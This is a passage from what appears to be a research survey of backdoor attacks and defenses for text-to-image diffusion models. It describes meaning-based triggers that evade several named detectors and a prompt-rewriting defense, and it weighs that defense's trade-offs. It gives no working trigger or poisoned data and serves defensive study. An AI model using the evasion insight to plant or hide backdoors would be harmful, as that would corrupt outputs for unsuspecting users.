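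*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered by a meaning, however the user words it. It reports that T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I are much less effective against such triggers. NDDL's word-by-word search could also miss them, because replacing one word may leave the meaning intact.

*PEPPER* (2025) rewrites every prompt instead of trying to detect triggered ones. The new prompt is longer and differs in meaning but should produce a similar-looking picture, and the rewriting makes the trigger less likely to work. Replacing words with synonyms didn't stop the backdoors, but long, detailed prompts weakened them. This approach removes the base-rate problem because no request is refused by mistake, but every honest user gets a picture made from a prompt they didn't write.
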